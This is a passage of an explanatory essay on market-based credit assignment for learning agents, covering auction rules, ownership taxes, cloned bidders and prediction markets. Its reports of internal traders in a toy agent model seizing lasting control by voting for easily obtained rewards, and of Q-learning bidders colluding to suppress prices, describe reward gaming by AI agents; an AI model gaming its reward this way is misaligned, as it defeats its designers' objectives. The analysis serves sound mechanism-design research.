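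If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice can't rely on this arrangement, so she sets the price to the average vote she expects. If her signal tells her something about Bob's, anyone who knows the model can use that price to work out her signal, even if she later votes against it. Honest voters who stay out of the market therefore make its prices more informative.

However, they have to stay out very often to prevent collusion. Under the logarithmic rule, if Alice is 52% sure that Bob's signal is 0, collusion persists unless Bob stays out at least 83% of the time. If she is exactly 60% sure, the threshold is 100%, so collusion persists no matter how unlikely Bob is to trade. If she is 82% sure, the threshold is 96%.

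These thresholds come from a setting that favours collusion, since two people control the whole result and trade in a fixed order. Chakraborty and Das expect weaker incentives when each person has little influence. They sketch an extension with additional voters who don't trade. It has the same two kinds of equilibrium, but Bob's trade can reveal his own signal in the collusive one. They don't test the model on people.

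A village well is closer to the two-player model than a national election is, because the surveyor, the driller and the fitter can each ruin the result alone. A reward contract limits the danger of sabotage because it pays more when the well succeeds, so a driller who holds one profits from doing good work. Sabotage becomes tempting when the market also sells contracts that pay out if the hole is dry, as prediction markets do. If prices also determine which action is taken, traders may have reason to misreport their beliefs to change that choice.

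## Should the owner of a plan be able to refuse a sale?

If a market sells each step of a plan separately, losing one step to a higher bidder can cost the plan's owner far more than the price of that step.

Suppose a driller needs a rig for three consecutive days to finish a well that will bring him 100. The rig usually costs 20 a day, so he expects to spend 60 and profit by 40. He pays 20 on each of the first two days. On the third day, somebody else offers 90 for the rig, to use on a job worth 90 to them. If the driller has less than 90 left, he loses the rig and has spent 40 on an unfinished hole, and the village gets a job worth 90 instead of a well worth 100. A richer driller would outbid the newcomer, since the last day decides whether he gets 100 or nothing, but he would then have paid 130 in total for a well that brings him 100.

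Designers of radio spectrum auctions call this the *exposure problem*. Posner and Weyl (2017) explain in *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* that a phone company that wants national coverage needs many licences, and must commit to the earlier ones before it knows what the later ones will cost. Bidders who foresee this will offer less for the first step, or won't start at all.

*The Hyena problem in long-term planning* proposes a lump-sum bid, which removes this risk. If the driller can buy all three days in a single payment, he knows the full cost before he begins.

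A single price also makes the plan easier to resell. Posner and Weyl give the example of a painting in three panels, each worth $1 million to the owner on its own, but $10 million as a set. If she had to price the panels separately, they estimate she would ask at least $9 million for each, to cover the damage to the set. A collector willing to pay $11 million for the whole painting would then have to pay at least $27 million. They propose letting her list the painting as one item, at about $10 million.

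The market still needs a rule for who may buy out a plan that is under way. Some interruptions are worthwhile. If the job on the third day were worth 120, abandoning the well would be better, and a driller who was free to refuse would accept any offer above 100. Forcing him to sell at the price he paid would also allow harmful interruptions, and would even take away his pay for ordinary work. Suppose drilling costs 10 a day, so that the plan is worth 70 at the start and 90 after two days' work. A rival could wait those two days and then take the plan for just over 70, without any coin flip.

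### How a rich owner stays in charge

If owners are allowed to refuse a sale, the market has an *incumbency advantage*. According to *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a bidder that starts out rich can buy very long plans for less than they are worth and use the steady income to keep everyone else out. The comment gives no numbers, but a simple example shows how this could happen.

Suppose the market sells the right to run the village pump for 100 days. A rich bidder would earn 1 a day from it. A newcomer would earn 2 a day but has only 5 to spend. Because bidders must pay in advance, the newcomer can't offer more than 5 for something worth 200 to it. The rich bidder gets the pump for just over 5 and collects 100. At the next sale, it is almost 95 richer and the newcomer still has 5, so the rich bidder wins again.

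An owner with the right to refuse may still sell. It would accept 150 for the 100 days, but the newcomer doesn't have 150. Unless a lender recognises its ability, the newcomer can't buy, even though it is the better agent.

Selling the pump one day at a time would solve this. The newcomer could bid just over 1 for the first day and earn 2. To stop it, the rich bidder would have to pay 2 for a day on which it earns only 1, and it couldn't do that forever. But daily sales would expose the driller to interruption again. A long sale lets a good agent finish its plan, though it also lets a mediocre agent keep control.

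The problem also came up in an online discussion of a toy model of a rational agent, in which internal traders bet on beliefs, bid for control of the agent's actions over several time steps, and vote on which outcomes count as reward. A critic suggested that a trader could grow rich, vote for a reward that was easy to get, and collect it repeatedly. The model's author replied that other traders would bid up the price of the actions that earned this reward. The rich trader could then profit only by rewarding outcomes that nobody else could achieve, which is much harder. The author also wanted votes to have diminishing returns, so that spending 100 times as much would buy less than 100 times the influence.

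The critic still objected that a trader with most of the money could choose an easy task that others could do equally well, and keep reinvesting its income to stay in control forever. The critic saw two real cures but disliked both: letting the agent explore at random, or giving money to other traders at random. The author had argued earlier that a model shouldn't rule out such takeovers completely, because people also get trapped in this way, for example in cults. The aim is to choose settings that make them unlikely.

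The pump example supports the critic, since competition can raise the price only if the competitors have money. But both remedies, subsidies and random exploration, have drawbacks. The allowances in the BRIA auction are a subsidy of this kind, and they work because every sale lasts for a single round. When a sale lasts 100 rounds, a newcomer that has saved enough may still have to wait for the next sale. Random exploration interrupts plans. If the market gives each step of a ten-step plan to a random bidder 5% of the time, only about 60% of plans finish undisturbed, so it would be safer to explore between plans.

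### An owner that names its own price

Under one compromise between forced sale and a right to refuse, owners state what their property is worth, pay a tax on that amount, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. The economist Arnold Harberger proposed this in 1965 as a way for developing countries to raise revenue. Weyl and Zhang (2016), in *Ownership of the Means of Production*, recommend it for assets such as publicly owned natural resources, and Posner and Weyl want to extend it to most property.

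The tax discourages owners from asking too much, and the threat of a sale discourages them from asking too little. Posner and Weyl consider a yearly tax of 30% on property that has a 30% chance each year of attracting a buyer who values it more than the owner does. If the owner raises its price by 10, it expects to gain 3 from a possible sale but pays 3 more in tax, so it has no reason to ask for more than the property is worth to it.

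Neither article discusses reward contracts, so this calculation is a new application of the rule. The contract pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails, and the tax is 5% of the price in force after the coin lands. The owner can ask for 15 before the flip and lower the price to 5 if the coin comes up tails, or fix the price at 15 in advance.

| Owner's price | Income after tax on heads | Income after tax on tails | Average |
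|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after the coin | 15 − 0.75 = 14.25 | 5 − 0.25 = 4.75 | 9.50 |
| Fixed at 15 | 15 − 0.75 = 14.25 | 5 − 0.75 = 4.25 | 9.25 |

Either way, a late bidder has to pay 15 on heads and gains nothing. The owner can afford to pay more than 9 for the contract, compared with 5 under a forced sale at the original price. The safe action pays 7, or 6.65 after tax, so the market chooses the better action under both policies.

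The difference between a fixed price and one the owner can lower matters more when another agent can improve the result. Suppose a more skilled agent could raise the reward after tails from 5 to 14. If the price is fixed at 15, this agent won't buy, and the reward stays at 5. If the owner has lowered its price to 5, the agent buys and the reward rises to 14. A good ownership rule should keep out late bidders who would only take a share of the reward, and let in agents who can increase it.

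A fixed price can also put good but risky actions at a disadvantage. For example, an action that pays 100 one time in ten and otherwise nothing earns 10 on average. If the price is fixed at 100, the owner pays 5 in tax every time, which leaves an average of 5, and the safe action wins. If the owner can change its price, the contract is worth 9.5. The tax then takes the same 5% of every action's expected reward and doesn't affect their ranking.

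The owner still has to act before the late bidder. Posner and Weyl would let owners change their prices at any time, so a careful owner can keep the price at 15 until the coin has landed, but one that leaves it at 10 will still lose the contract on heads. They also suggest letting buyers freeze a price while they inspect the property, for a fee of perhaps 1%. A late bidder could then pay 0.10 just before the coin flip to freeze the contract's price at 10, which would be an option worth 2.50.

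Posner and Weyl would protect owners from sudden interruptions by letting them declare a period, perhaps up to a year or two, during which they keep possession. Others get a last chance to buy before the period begins. After that, the owner may raise the price but not lower it, and a buyer has to wait until the period ends to take over. This would suit the driller, who needs the rig for three days. It would work less well for the coin contract if the period ran until the payout, because the skilled agent would take over too late to improve the reward.

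### How high should the tax be?

In the tails case, we assumed that the owner would ask for no more than 5. But a 5% tax gives it little reason to be so modest if it expects a better agent to appear. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one will, and that the contract is equally likely to be worth any amount between 5 and 15 to that agent. If the owner asks for a price *P*, its expected income is

5 + 0.3 × (15 − *P*)/10 × (*P* − 5) − tax rate × *P*.

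The middle term is the expected profit from a sale. Finding the best price for each tax rate gives the following results.

| Tax rate | Owner's best price | Better agents turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.00 | 50% |
| 5% | 9.17 | 42% |
| 10% | 8.33 | 33% |
| 30% | 5.00 | 0% |

As Posner and Weyl predict, the owner asks exactly what the plan is worth to them when the tax rate equals the chance that a better buyer appears. A 10% tax removes only a third of the owner's markup but recovers five ninths of the value lost through missed sales, because reducing the markup restores the most valuable of those sales first.

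A high tax discourages owners from improving what they own. In another of Posner and Weyl's examples, an owner can spend $75,000 to raise the value of an asset from $100,000 to $200,000. With a 30% tax, she would keep only $70,000 of the gain, so she doesn't invest. With a 10% tax, she would keep $90,000, so she invests.

*Depreciating Licenses* (Weyl and Zhang, 2021) analyses this trade-off in a related system that uses a second-price auction instead of a price named by the owner. At regular intervals, the owner of a licence must bid against possible buyers. If the owner wins, it pays a fixed share of the second-highest bid to the administrator and keeps the licence. If a buyer wins, the administrator takes the same share of the price and the owner gets the rest. A share of 0% gives the owner a permanent licence, while a share of 100% amounts to renting the licence one period at a time.

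Under fairly mild assumptions, the best share lies strictly between these extremes. When owners pay nothing, they invest until another dollar of investment brings in only a dollar, so discouraging that last dollar loses almost nothing, while the sales that a small share makes possible are worth much more. The same argument applies in reverse starting from 100%. In one numerical example, the best share is about 34% and improves the total result by around 2%, although Weyl and Zhang say these figures are only illustrative.

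Long plans call for a much lower share, because the owner has to pay it again in every period before the reward arrives. If an investment pays off *n* periods later and the share is τ, the owner keeps only

(1 − τ)^(*n* + 1)

of the value it adds. With a share of 5% and a delay of ten periods, that is about 57%. An agent that prepares the way for a distant success would therefore receive little more than half the credit it deserves. Lowering the share would give it more, but would also let owners ask for higher prices and turn away more of the agents who could do better.

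A tax on named prices doesn't help a newcomer that has no money, either. The owner of the pump can keep control by naming a price just above 5, since the newcomer can't pay more, and the tax on that is only about 0.25. The market could divide the tax among the other bidders, much as Posner and Weyl suggest using the revenue for a universal basic income. The newcomer's savings would then grow, and the owner would have to name a higher price to keep control. This wouldn't create new money, unlike the allowances in a BRIA auction.

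### What no ownership rule can achieve

Could a cleverer rule let every better agent in, and still leave the owner free to refuse? Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that it generally couldn't. They consider a seller and a buyer who each know what an item is worth to them but are uncertain about its value to the other. The possible values form two continuous ranges that overlap, so either person might value the item more. In that case, no trading procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

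- The procedure is incentive-compatible.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade provides a subsidy.
- The item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

A seller can gain by overstating what the item is worth to them, and a buyer can gain by understating it. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each proposes a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of their own value plus 1/4, while the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus 1/12. A seller who values the item at 0.5 therefore asks for about 0.58, and a buyer who values it at 0.7 offers 0.55. They don't trade, although both would have gained from a price of 0.6.

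These two trade only when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's by at least 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better on average in this case. The procedure completes 9 out of every 16 worthwhile sales, but it achieves about 84% of the possible benefit because the sales it misses are those with the least to gain. For every worthwhile sale to happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 each time the two meet, which equals their average possible gain from trading.

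The theorem doesn't explain the late bidder's profit. Once the coin has landed, the owner and the late bidder can both see whether the contract is worth 15 or 5, so neither has a private valuation to hide. The theorem becomes relevant when a bidder has skills that the owner can't judge, or when the owner knows more than the bidder about how well the plan is going.

The result also depends on which values are possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3. They should trade only when the values are 1 and 3, and that is the only case in which both accept a fixed price of 2. But this stops working if there is even a small chance of values throughout the ranges from 1 to 4 for the seller and 0 to 3 for the buyer.

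Ownership rules can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by giving up one of its conditions. If the plan is rented out one period at a time, the owner loses the right to keep it and the incentive to improve it. According to Weyl and Zhang, an outside subsidy could achieve both goals, but the payer would have to cover the difference between the buyer's and the seller's values at every sale. In a market of learning agents, the subsidy would bring in unearned money from outside the economy, which Baum and Durdanovic's agents learned to exploit.

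Taxing a named price makes the owner pay even when nobody buys, so it also gives up the guarantee that the owner won't lose by taking part. No single rate suits every owner. In the table above, a 30% tax leads an owner to name its true value if the contract is worth 5 to it. If the contract is worth 10 to the owner, the chance of meeting a better buyer is only 15%, and the owner's best price under the same tax is 7.5. An agent that could make only 8 from the contract would then buy it from an owner who could make 10. The market can't set the right rate without knowing the owner's private value, which the tax was supposed to reveal.

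A fixed price may still be good enough. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a suitable fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) points out that fixing the price from outside removes the impossibility for a single item, if we ask only for the trades that both sides would accept at that price. The impossibility returns with several units or several kinds of goods. A plan whose steps have separate prices is such a case, which is one more reason to sell it as a single item.

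## Do second prices and copied bidders keep bids honest?

An ownership rule determines who may sell a plan, but the seller is still underpaid if buyers bid less than they think the plan is worth. A second-price auction removes one reason to bid low, because the winner pays the second-highest bid instead of its own.

### Why the truth is the best bid

Garrido-Merchán shows this by working through the cases. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7. If it bids 10, it wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If it bids 12, it still pays 7 and gains 3, but if it bids 5, it loses the auction and gains nothing. If the bidder instead values the item at 5, an honest bid would lose the auction and gain it nothing. If it bids 8, it wins but pays 7 for an item it values at 5, a loss of 2.

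More generally, let *v* be the bidder's value and *m* the highest rival bid. Winning brings *v* − *m* and losing brings 0, so the bidder wants to win when *m* is below *v* and lose when *m* is above it. Bidding *v* achieves this for every *m*, so the bidder doesn't have to guess its rivals' bids. Economists call such a strategy *dominant*, meaning that it is best whatever the others do.

The proof covers a single sale to a bidder that knows *v*. In a market for credit, *v* may depend on what the next buyer will pay, or on information that only a rival has.

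### Paying for the effect on others

The second price also has a meaning of its own. If the bidder with a value of 10 had stayed away, the rival would have had an item worth 7 to it. The winner therefore pays exactly what its presence costs the others. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism*, or VCG, extends this rule to any group decision. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it, and the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total. In the most common version, agent *i* then pays

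payment(*i*) = best total the others could have without *i* − total the others have now.

In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three bidders compete for two items. The first values item A at 6, the second values item B at 5, and the third values the pair at 9 but has no use for either item alone. The mechanism gives A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the third would get both items, and the others' total value would be 9. With the first bidder, it is 5, so the first bidder pays the difference, 4. By the same reasoning, the second pays 9 − 6 = 3, and the third pays nothing.

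The first bidder gains 6 − 4 = 2, which is also the total with it, 11, minus the best total without it, 9. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula:

gain(*i*) = total for everyone − best total without *i*.

This is again the difference reward, in the version that removes the agent and lets the others rearrange themselves. The agent's report can't change the second term, so the agent does best by maximizing the first term, which it does by telling the truth.

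VCG also shares a weakness with difference rewards, because the amounts needn't add up to the value created. The bidders pay 7 in total for two items worth 11 to them. An earlier agent that made both items and received those payments would get 7 in credit for creating 11 in value.

### A market for states

Chang and colleagues apply the second-price auction to long sequences of actions. They start from a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. They then turn every action into an agent. The "move right" agent, for example, can only move right, and it decides only how much to bid for the chance to do so.

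Losing bidders gain nothing. The agent that wins a state also sells the state that results, so its gain is

gain = reward + γ × highest bid for the next state − second-highest bid for this state,

where γ is the factor by which one step of delay shrinks a reward. The first two terms are the agent's revenue, so they take the place of *v* in the proof above.

Call the total reward expected from taking a given action, if the best actions follow, the *action value* (researchers usually write it as Q). The state value is the highest action value in that state. Chang and colleagues build their result in steps:

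1. If every agent bids its action value, the highest bidder is always the agent with the best action, so the market as a whole behaves optimally. Baum had already observed this informally.
2. If winning a state were worth exactly the action value to each agent, honest bidding would be dominant, by the argument for a single auction. But this assumes that the agents know the values the market is supposed to discover.
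3. If later agents bid their action values, the winner's revenue is the reward plus γ times the highest action value in the next state. That is the definition of its own action value, so honest bidding is its best reply.

The third step makes honest bidding a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. This is weaker than dominance because an agent's revenue now depends on how others bid later. The result is stronger when the last step is fixed, since only the reward remains to be won there and honesty is dominant. Agents at the step before can then rely on honest bids after them, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier step. Honest bidding is the only equilibrium left if we repeatedly delete strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

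These propositions identify an equilibrium for the bids, but they don't prove that learning agents will reach it. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) classifies the finished design as a temporal-difference method, but Sutton's convergence proofs for temporal-difference learning don't settle the question because they don't cover competition between agents.

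### The gap between the two highest bids

The formula for the winner's gain has a hole in it. The seller of a state receives the highest bid, but the buyer pays only the second-highest. In the village, a driller who goes deep values a marked valley site at 80, and one who goes shallow values it at 50. If both bid honestly, the deep driller pays 50 and the surveyor is due 80. Chang and colleagues compare three ways of handling the difference:

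| Payment rule | Deep driller pays | Surveyor receives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Its own bid | The same amount | The driller has a reason to bid just over 50 |
| Vickrey | 50 | 80 | Somebody outside the market must add 30 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | 50 | 50 | The surveyor loses 30 of her credit |

Missing credit can lead to a wrong choice. Suppose the surveyor could also mark a riverbank site, worth 60 to the deep driller and 55 to the shallow one. Under the credit-conserving rule, she would receive 55 for the riverbank and 50 for the valley, so she would mark the riverbank. The village would lose 20 in expected value.

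The plain Vickrey rule has the opposite problem. The deep driller could bid 500 for the valley and still pay only 50, while the surveyor would receive 500. The driller has no reason to lower its bid, and the surveyor would learn to prefer whichever site attracts the most exaggerated bids. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

Their remedy is to put at least two copies of every agent into the market. Two deep drillers have the same action value, so at the honest equilibrium both bid 80 for the valley. The highest and second-highest bids are then equal, so under all three payment rules the winner pays 80 and the surveyor receives 80. She would get only 60 for the riverbank, so she marks the valley. The theorem for this *cloned Vickrey society* is that honest bidding is an equilibrium and that the winner pays what it bid. The seller therefore receives the full state value without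 a subsidy.

Dishonest equilibria also exist. In an example from Chang and colleagues, one agent values a state at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 2 and bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to beat it. Neither has a reason to change, so the agent that values the state less gets to act. Chang and colleagues argue that copies discourage such bids. A copy that also bids 0 would leave the equilibrium in place, but in their experiments each pair of copies shared one bidding policy, so if one copy bids about 100, so does the other. The winner then pays about 100 for something worth 1, and both learn to bid less. They also tried copies that learned separately, and found little difference in the market's overall performance.

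### What the learning agents did

The experiments test whether agents find the honest equilibrium when they start without knowing any values. Each agent's bidding policy was a neural network that took the state as input and drew a random bid between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues trained it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using only the agent's own gain in each auction.

The simplest task had a single state and four actions with fixed rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Honest agents should learn to bid those amounts. In each round, a random selection of agents sat out so that weaker ones sometimes won and could learn what winning was worth. The second-price auction with copied bidders produced bids closest to the true values and chose actions best, compared with a first-price auction, a second-price auction without copies, and agents that received the reward but paid no price.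 Without copies, second-price bids were more spread out, because a winner whose bid is far above its nearest rival's has little reason to learn its action's exact value.

A longer task placed the agents at one end of a row of six positions. The only reward was 0.8 for reaching the other end within 20 steps. There were only two kinds of agent, "move left" and "move right".

| Payment rule | Bids without copies | Bids with copies |
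|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Close to 0 | Positive along the whole row |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Close to 0 | Positive along the whole row, and closer to the true action values |
| Vickrey | Close to the true values, but "left" outbid "right" | The same |

Bids are near 0 for different reasons in the two systems. In the bucket brigade, an agent without a close rival bids as little as it can. Under the credit-conserving rule, an agent may bid honestly but receives only the second-highest bid for its work, so value shrinks with each step back from the goal.

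The bubbles under the plain Vickrey rule did a lot of damage even though the bids were nearly right. With the discount of 0.99 that Chang and colleagues used, moving right from the second position is worth about 0.78 and moving left about 0.76, because a step in the wrong direction only causes a delay. Overbidding by 0.02 is therefore enough to send the agents the wrong way. None of the markets without copies found the best policy, and the credit-conserving market with copies learned it from the least experience.

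A third task shows that honest bids alone don't guarantee a good result. The agents move between two useful states, 0 and 1. In state 1, "left" earns 0.5 and moves to state 0, while "right" earns 0.3 and stays in state 1. In state 0, "right" earns 0.5 and returns to state 1, but "left" leads to a trap with endless losses. The best policy is to alternate between states 0 and 1, earning 0.5 per step.

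Without copies, only "right" bids above 0 in state 0, so the second-highest bid there is 0. Under the credit-conserving rule, the agent that moves to state 0 then sells it for nothing. In state 1, "left" honestly bids 0.5, its immediate reward. Ignoring the discount, "right" honestly bids 0.8, because it can earn 0.3 and then sell state 1 again for the 0.5 that "left" bids. "Right" therefore wins every time, and the market earns 0.3 per step forever. With copies, state 0 sells for its full price, which makes the move to it worthwhile, and the market with copies did learn a better policy.

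Chang and colleagues also let agents choose between ready-made skills. In a world of two rooms, one skill opened a red door, another reached a green square and a third reached a blue one. The agents first learned a task that rewarded the green square, then had to adapt when the reward moved to the blue one. The market adapted much faster than a single network choosing among the same three skills. The network also changed more of its internal settings during the switch, which fits the idea that credit in the market reached only the agents involved. In another task, agents rotated and shifted distorted images of digits until a fixed classifier could read them. Each image needed two correct changes, and the market averaged a score of 0.933 out of 1.

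These results come from small tasks with three to five training runs each. They still support the claim about copies, because removing the copies led to the failures that the theory predicts. The theory also allows for chance, since an action value is an average, but none of these tasks was built around an event like the coin flip.

### Copies that see the coin, and copies that don't

The earlier contract pays 15 on heads and 5 on tails. If the market sells it again on Day 2 in a second-price auction, two identical bidders who have both seen the coin bid 15 after heads and 5 after tails, so the seller receives 10 on average. Competing buyers on Day 1 can therefore offer the full 10, and the agent that set up action *a* again gets credit for everything it created. A forced sale at the old price leads to the same average, because competition leaves the two late bidders no share of the gain.

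The result depends on the second bidder seeing the coin before it bids. Suppose it runs the same program but sees the coin too late, so it bids its average value of 10. After heads, the informed bidder wins and pays 10. After tails, the uninformed bidder wins and pays 5, the informed bidder's bid. The seller gets 7.5 on average.

Adding a second uninformed bidder makes things worse. If both bid 10, then after tails one of them pays 10 for a contract worth 5. Because they are copies that always bid the same amount, they keep losing money until both have lowered their bids to 5. The informed bidder then pays 5 after heads too.

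| Bidders on Day 2 | Price after heads | Price after tails | Average for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two who saw the coin | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| One who saw it, one who bids 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| One who saw it, two who didn't and bid alike | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the last row, the break-even bid under forced sale is 5 again, which again leads to the choice of a safe action worth 7. Copying every program doesn't remove the late bidder's advantage if one of them still gets news faster. The proof of honest bidding doesn't apply to the uninformed bidders, because the contract's value to them depends on something their rival knows.

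### Bidders who think beyond one sale

The proposition about honest bids also assumes that agents are *myopic*, meaning that each cares only about its gain from the present transaction. An agent that looks further ahead can profit from the Vickrey rule even if it has a copy. Suppose the driller also bids for the finished well, which has water and is worth 100. Its copy bids 100 and the driller bids 1,000, so the driller pays 100 as the buyer and receives 1,000 as the seller. The extra 900 comes from whoever covers the gap between the two bids. A myopic driller would have no reason to bid 1,000, because the higher bid adds nothing to its gain from the second sale taken alone. The credit-conserving rule prevents this, since the driller would receive only the 100 that it paid.

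Even without a subsidy, bidding honestly on each item can be a poor strategy when items are sold in a series. Ng and colleagues simulate two oil refineries that need pollution permits. A second-price auction sells 15,000 permits a day in five lots of 3,000, and the first refinery emits half as much as the second for the same output. If each bids what the next lot would add to its operating profit, the first refinery bids $8.4 million for the first lot and the second refinery bids $6.1 million. The first refinery wins and pays $6.1 million. Another lot is worth much less to it, so the second refinery wins the next one for only $1.6 million.

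The first refinery would have done better to lose the opening lot. Its rival would then have valued a second lot at $2.4 million, and the first refinery could have bought its permits for that price, saving $3.7 million. Its honest bid was best for that auction alone, but also affected what it paid later.

Copies create a problem when agents can choose whether to take part. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out that a winner who pays exactly what a state is worth makes no profit. Firms that run their own agents would have no reason to join such a market, and even less reason to supply a second copy that competes away their margin. They would also try to stop rivals from copying their models. Having a single buyer would not solve the problem, because it could bid the minimum and leave earlier agents without revenue. Gemp and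 colleagues therefore study markets between these extremes, where language models of differing cost and skill compete.

A designer who runs every agent inside one program can create the copies without offering them a profit. For that designer, how the copies learn to interact matters more.

### Bidders who share the profit

Two copies that cared about their combined gain would have no reason to compete. If both bid 0 for the valley site, one gets it for nothing, and together they can gain 80 while the surveyor receives no credit. Identical bidders may easily settle on this arrangement, since each can expect the other to behave as it does.

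Ng and colleagues show how learning agents can reach a similar outcome. They replaced the two refineries' simple bidding rule with Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. The agents saw how many permits each refinery had won so far and could choose among 170 bids from $0 to $8.4 million, but they couldn't send messages.

In one experiment, both agents received the winner's profit as their reward. They learned to drive the average permit price to zero and made a combined profit of $19.49 million. Under the simple rule, the auction had collected $11.2 million, or roughly $750 per permit, and the refineries had kept $8.4 million, for a total of $19.6 million. The collusion therefore hardly reduced the total value that the permits produced, but it moved the seller's share to the buyers. In a market for credit, the seller is the agent whose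 earlier action made the state valuable, and its revenue is the credit.

Ng and colleagues rewarded the two agents for doing well together, so the experiment shows that agents rewarded this way can learn to collude merely by watching who holds the permits. It doesn't show that selfish agents will collude. When each agent was rewarded only for its own profit, the price still settled at about $100, and each refinery made around $9 million. The agents may have been tacitly cooperating, or they may have learned to wait for cheaper lots, which would also bring the price down. When each agent also lost reward whenever its rival profited, the price fluctuated around $550. All of these runs used the same random seed and only two bidders.

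Selfish learners have behaved better in a simpler setting. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compared Q-learning bidders in repeated first-price and second-price auctions. In second-price auctions, the bidders converged to what theory predicts for a single auction. In first-price auctions, they settled on much lower bids, which resembled tacit collusion. One possible reason is that when both bidders bid low in a second-price auction, any higher bid is profitable in the short run, so a learner that experiments is likely to discover one. In a first-price auction, only a bid slightly above the current level is profitable.

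*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cautions that this difference comes entirely from experiments with Q-learning. Bidding systems on the major auction platforms mostly solve a different problem, which is how to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Agents in a market for credit are closer to the Q-learners because they also learn what things are worth from repeated play. The comparison therefore supports using second prices for them, provided that each agent's reward depends only on its own profit.

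## Can conditional bids or a prediction market remove the problem?

Copied bidders protect the price of a reward contract only if at least two of them see the coin in time. The comment that introduced the Hyena problem suggests making the owner's bid conditional on the coin, a remedy that doesn't depend on rivals.

In the example, the owner bids 15 if the coin lands heads and 5 if it lands tails, and pays once the coin has landed. A late bidder would have to offer more than 15 on heads for a contract worth 15, so it gains nothing by waiting. The owner pays exactly what the contract is worth either way, which averages 10, so action *a* again beats the safe 7.

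### What conditional bids cost

The auction now has to compare a pair of bids with a single bid of 7, which requires the probability of heads. If heads came up only one time in ten, the bidder could still honestly offer the same pair, but it would be worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, and the safe action would be better. A bidder who offers one number has already accounted for the probability, whereas with conditional bids somebody else has to estimate it.

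Conditional bids also make the seller's pay depend on luck again. The agent that set up action *a* receives 15 or 5 instead of a steady 10. Its credit is right on average, but it needs more repetitions to learn what its work is worth.

The number of cases is a bigger problem. With *n* separate yes-or-no events, a complete bid needs a price for each of 2^*n* combinations, which is 1,024 for ten events and over a million for twenty. A bidder can list fewer prices if the reward follows a simple formula, but it still has to find the formula and watch every event.

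A bid that covers only some of the events gives partial protection. Suppose the reward is 5 plus 1 for each of ten coins that lands heads, so it averages 10, and a lone late bidder sees all ten coins. For each combination of results on the coins the bid covers, the owner can safely offer only the lowest reward still possible.

| Coins the bid depends on | Prices in the bid | Average break-even bid |
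|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |

The owner needs at least 32 prices to beat the safe action. But an owner who ignored the coins and paid 7 would lose only about 0.01 per purchase, because the reward falls below 7 about one time in a hundred. If the late bidder had to give up even 0.4% of its gain, the owner would break even. Conditional bids are therefore most useful when one or two large events determine the reward.

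The comment's own objection is that the owner has to keep track of information it wouldn't otherwise need. A bidder whose records show that action *a* has paid 10 on average can make a sensible single bid without knowing that a coin is involved. To make a conditional bid, it has to follow the same news as the late bidder. If it follows only a forecast that is right 80% of the time, while the late bidder sees the coin itself, tails remains possible after either forecast. The break-even bid is then 5 in both cases, so following the forecast doesn't help.

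### A separate market for beliefs

The comment's second suggestion is to leave such information to a separate prediction market, which pays traders for accurate beliefs. Bidders could then use its prices instead of following the news themselves. If a share that pays 1 on heads costs 0.5, the auction can also use that price to value bids of 15 and 5 together at 10.

The market could protect the owner more directly if a buyer in a forced sale had to pay the traders' current forecast of the reward instead of the owner's old price. The forecast would be 10 on Day 1 and move to 15 or 5 on Day 2, so the owner would get full value without looking at the coin.

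This works only if somebody reports the news promptly. An automatic market maker can pay for that by rewarding each trader who improves the forecast, here by the reduction in squared error. An early trader who moves the forecast from 7 to 10 receives (15 − 7)² − (15 − 10)² = 39 on heads and (5 − 7)² − (5 − 10)² = −21 on tails, for an average of 9. A late trader who then moves it to 15 on heads or 5 on tails receives 25 either way. The market's sponsor pays for both improvements, so traders who wait for the news no longer reduce what earlier traders earn.

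But the late trader may also bid for the reward contract. If the coin landed heads, it could buy the contract at the old forecast of 10 and report the news a moment later. To prevent this, sales would have to wait until forecasters had time to react. Even then, a bidder who could see the coin when others couldn't would have an advantage.

The sponsor also has to pay for forecasts that are relevant to a decision, and may not know in advance which facts will affect it. A trader can earn just as much by predicting a distant town's rainfall as by predicting the coin.

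Untried actions cause another problem. Nobody flips the coin unless the auction chooses action *a*, so a forecast for *a* that is too low may never be corrected, as in Garrabrant's example of the rich trader. According to the comment, tying the two markets too closely could bring this problem back. The BRIA auction avoids it by testing ambitious promises, but a market for beliefs needs another way to settle bets about untried actions.

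### How a decision market can reward a lie

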